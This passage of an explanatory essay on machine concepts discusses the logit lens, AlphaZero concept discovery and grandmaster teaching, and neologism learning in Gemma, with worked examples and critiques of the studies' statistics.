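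In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest words at each token. With the most extensive removal, the model's accuracy on questions with an intermediate step dropped to almost zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. They call the unaffected tasks "automatic", but admit that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks these will be, and that one could simply define automatic tasks as the ones that don't need the expressible part. The Spanish passage is stronger evidence for the distinction because each task involved the same information.

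The paper compares the expressible part to a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information available for conscious report. It takes no position on whether models have subjective experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and say that the research was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions.

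The lens also has practical limits as a tool for explanation. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers. A list such as "spider" and "legs" doesn't show how the model got from webs to spiders. Each direction belongs to a single token, so the basic version can't produce names that take several tokens to write. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* extends this kind of reading to longer phrases, but both methods are limited to existing words, so a concept that people have no word for could appear, at best, as a mixture of words for related things.

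## Chess concepts that were taught without words

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that people don't have yet and tried to teach them by example. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games. It still learned many human chess concepts, which *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* accurately predicted from its network's activations.

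### Finding a direction in the activations

AlphaZero's two main components are a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program that tries out sequences of moves and replies. The search records the continuation AlphaZero selected and others it rated lower.

For each concept $c$, Schut and colleagues look for a weighted sum of activations that is higher at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of a worse one:

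$$\min \|\mathbf{v}_c\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}_c^\top \mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}_c^\top \mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the list of weights, and $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ are one layer's activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the worse continuation. $\|\mathbf{v}_c\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small tends to leave most of them at zero. The inequality needs a positive margin because all-zero weights would otherwise satisfy it.

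Suppose a layer has only three activations, with these values:

| Step | Preferred continuation | Worse continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5, 1) | (4, 3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 6, 2) | (2, 4, 1) |

The second activation is 2 higher in the preferred continuation at both steps. The first is equal at step 1, and the third is lower at step 1 but higher at step 2. With a margin of 1, the solution is (0, 0.5, 0). The weighted sum for the preferred continuation is then 2.5 at step 1 and 3 at step 2, compared with 1.5 and 2 for the other continuation.

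The solution is a direction in the network's activations. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

The weights define a concept exactly, but a chess player can't interpret them, since one of the layers used has 16,384 activations. The inequalities show only that the weighted sum is higher when AlphaZero prefers a continuation. To find out whether AlphaZero relies on the direction these weights define, someone would have to change the activations along it and see whether its move changes.

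### Choosing concepts worth teaching

Many of the directions were useless for teaching because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. Concepts from these positions probably developed late in training.

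For each direction, the researchers then collected other positions where the same inequalities hold, which they call prototypes. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used an early version of AlphaZero as a student. It agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

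Students trained on prototypes learned the concepts faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes had the same effect as 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have taught them something about chess in general as well as the concept.

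The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through its network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Bigl\|\mathbf{v}_c - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Bigr\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\|\mathbf{v}_c - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Bigr\|^2$$

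The $\mathbf{u}^h$ are directions from human games, the $\mathbf{u}^a$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number used from each. For example, suppose the concept is (1, 1) and $k$ is 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is also (1, 0), with an error of 1. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the best reconstruction is (0.84, 1.12), with an error of 0.04. The novelty score is 0.96.

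Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every $k$ they tried. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. At these rates, 1,000 candidates would yield about 17 concepts.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than the grandmasters' games do, but it doesn't prove that nobody has had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, and that novelty is hard to judge without a description in words.

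### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Each puzzle was a prototype, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move.

In the first phase, the grandmasters solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases and never named or described a concept.

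| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16 instead of 7 of 15.

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, which could easily happen by chance. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

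Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The changes for the 13 concepts are whole numbers and include two falls and three ties, so with this average the standard error can't be below about 0.3.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues compared the networks' lessons with random positions, but no grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the final test. The players might have learned only to expect a strange-looking move. The researchers consider this possibility but argue that top players routinely look for such moves anyway. Each player also had different concepts, so a large gain could have come from a quick learner or an easy concept. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would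 need a larger one.

### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a white bishop to e3, which develops the piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. White seems to have gained nothing and given Black a free pawn move.

In AlphaZero's continuation, Black castles. After an exchange on d4, White's queen captures a pawn there and Black's knight moves to g4. White takes the knight, lets a black bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is still better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If that pawn hadn't moved, White would be lost.

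Another puzzle for the same concept starts with the white queen moving to d2. Five moves later, White offers a pawn on b4, close to White's king on b1. Players would normally avoid opening the position there, but the offer gives White more space and an advantage. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four.

"Provoke a weakness near the enemy king" describes the bishop move but not the queen move. "Make a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice" covers both but omits the pawn on h6 that makes the queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving piece placement. That description would fit many good moves. They admit that their descriptions may not capture the whole idea, and that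 it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common.

The researchers also drew a graph linking the concept to ones that people had already labelled, including gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player can learn from these links what tends to accompany the concept, but not how to recognise it. The concept has only weights and examples, without the name and defining code that Shapiro's "double attack" had.

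### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts because they worry that familiar names make people assume too much. For example, calling a unit a "sentiment neuron" makes it easy to forget that the network's version of sentiment may differ from ours. A new word would remind people of that, much like McDermott's G0034. It would also have to be general enough to use in many situations, unlike a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, but more specific than "thing", which covers almost everything.

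A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add a token and train only its embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

They tried three words with Gemma, a Google language model:

- A word for obeying a length limit. Gemma never kept to the requested lengths when asked in ordinary English, but did so much more often with the new word.
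- A word for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right one. Random guessing reaches 69 per cent after ten. The new word made the guesses much more varied.
- A word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma gave answers to requests for "extremely" good ones in this sense an average of 3.8 out of 5, and answers to requests for "extremely not" good ones 3.2.

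The words for length and variety teach a human concept to a machine. Only the last word goes in the other direction, from machine to human, and its effect is modest. A person can use that word without knowing what Gemma values. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this difference between referring to a concept and understanding it.

The same three researchers and Oyvind Tafjord followed this up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt et al., 2025). They trained new words for seven kinds of answer and asked Gemma what each word meant. They then replaced the new word in a prompt with Gemma's description or synonym and checked whether the answers still changed in the same way. A score of 0 means no change from Gemma's usual answers, and 100 means the full change found in the training examples.

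| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

Another model, Gemini, wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. On average, the descriptions worked far better than single synonyms, though the one for "like" missed most of the effect.

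In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma had listed "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. The same request reduced Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. People wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief" and would be misled by it, so Hewitt and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym.

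A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate, either. The description for wrong answers scored 127, but its instructions were to produce things like random strings of characters and misspellings, which make answers wrong but don't define what "wrong" means. All these tests measure how models respond, so they can't show whether a person reading a description would recognise the answers it describes.

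### Concepts that people might never learn

Sometimes a concept lacks only a word. The invented relation p1 just had to be named "parent", and English speakers can learn what the Dutch mean by "gezelligheid", a kind of warm sociability. Naming such a concept makes it easier to mention and to combine with others.

A concept may instead have a definition that is too long to use. Naming the 240-test version of the door tree wouldn't have helped anyone apply it, because people needed a better primitive test, "height > width". In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but say the description could be too cumbersome for conversation.

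Some concepts may be impossible for people to learn, whatever definitions, examples or practice they get. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls machine concepts "alien" if they affect a model's behaviour but are fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. A failed lesson doesn't show that a concept is alien, although a successful one can rule that out. Grandmasters' scores fell on two of AlphaZero's concepts, but they had so few puzzles and a fixed amount of study time, so the drops could have many causes.

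Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important to its behaviour. People may need plenty of time, good concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture that their field depends on, and say they offer no arguments for its truth.

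They offer an analogy. Any Turing machine, an idealised computer, can simulate any other, and perhaps some intelligences can likewise explain any other of the same class. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person could in principle do every calculation in a model with 4 billion weights by hand. At one multiplication per second, a single token would take about 127 years, and the person might still have no idea why the model produced it. The principle avoids this objection by requiring concise explanations, but the dispute is over whether those always exist.

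The principle also can't be tested until someone defines the complexity class. If the class contained only intelligences that people can explain, the strong form would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about AlphaZero from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition to future work.

In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what they can't do. There is some evidence of such a gap in chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.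 This suggests the deeper layers represent the game differently from people, though people may still be able to learn what those layers represent.

The grandmasters' improvement gives some support to the weak principle, but Schut and colleagues had selected the concepts for being teachable, and the students were among the best chess players in the world. The rejected candidates don't count against the principle, since many may have been familiar ideas or patterns that occurred only once. A more demanding test would start with directions that AlphaZero has been shown to use to choose its moves, keep the ones that a weaker network fails to learn, and try to teach those to people.
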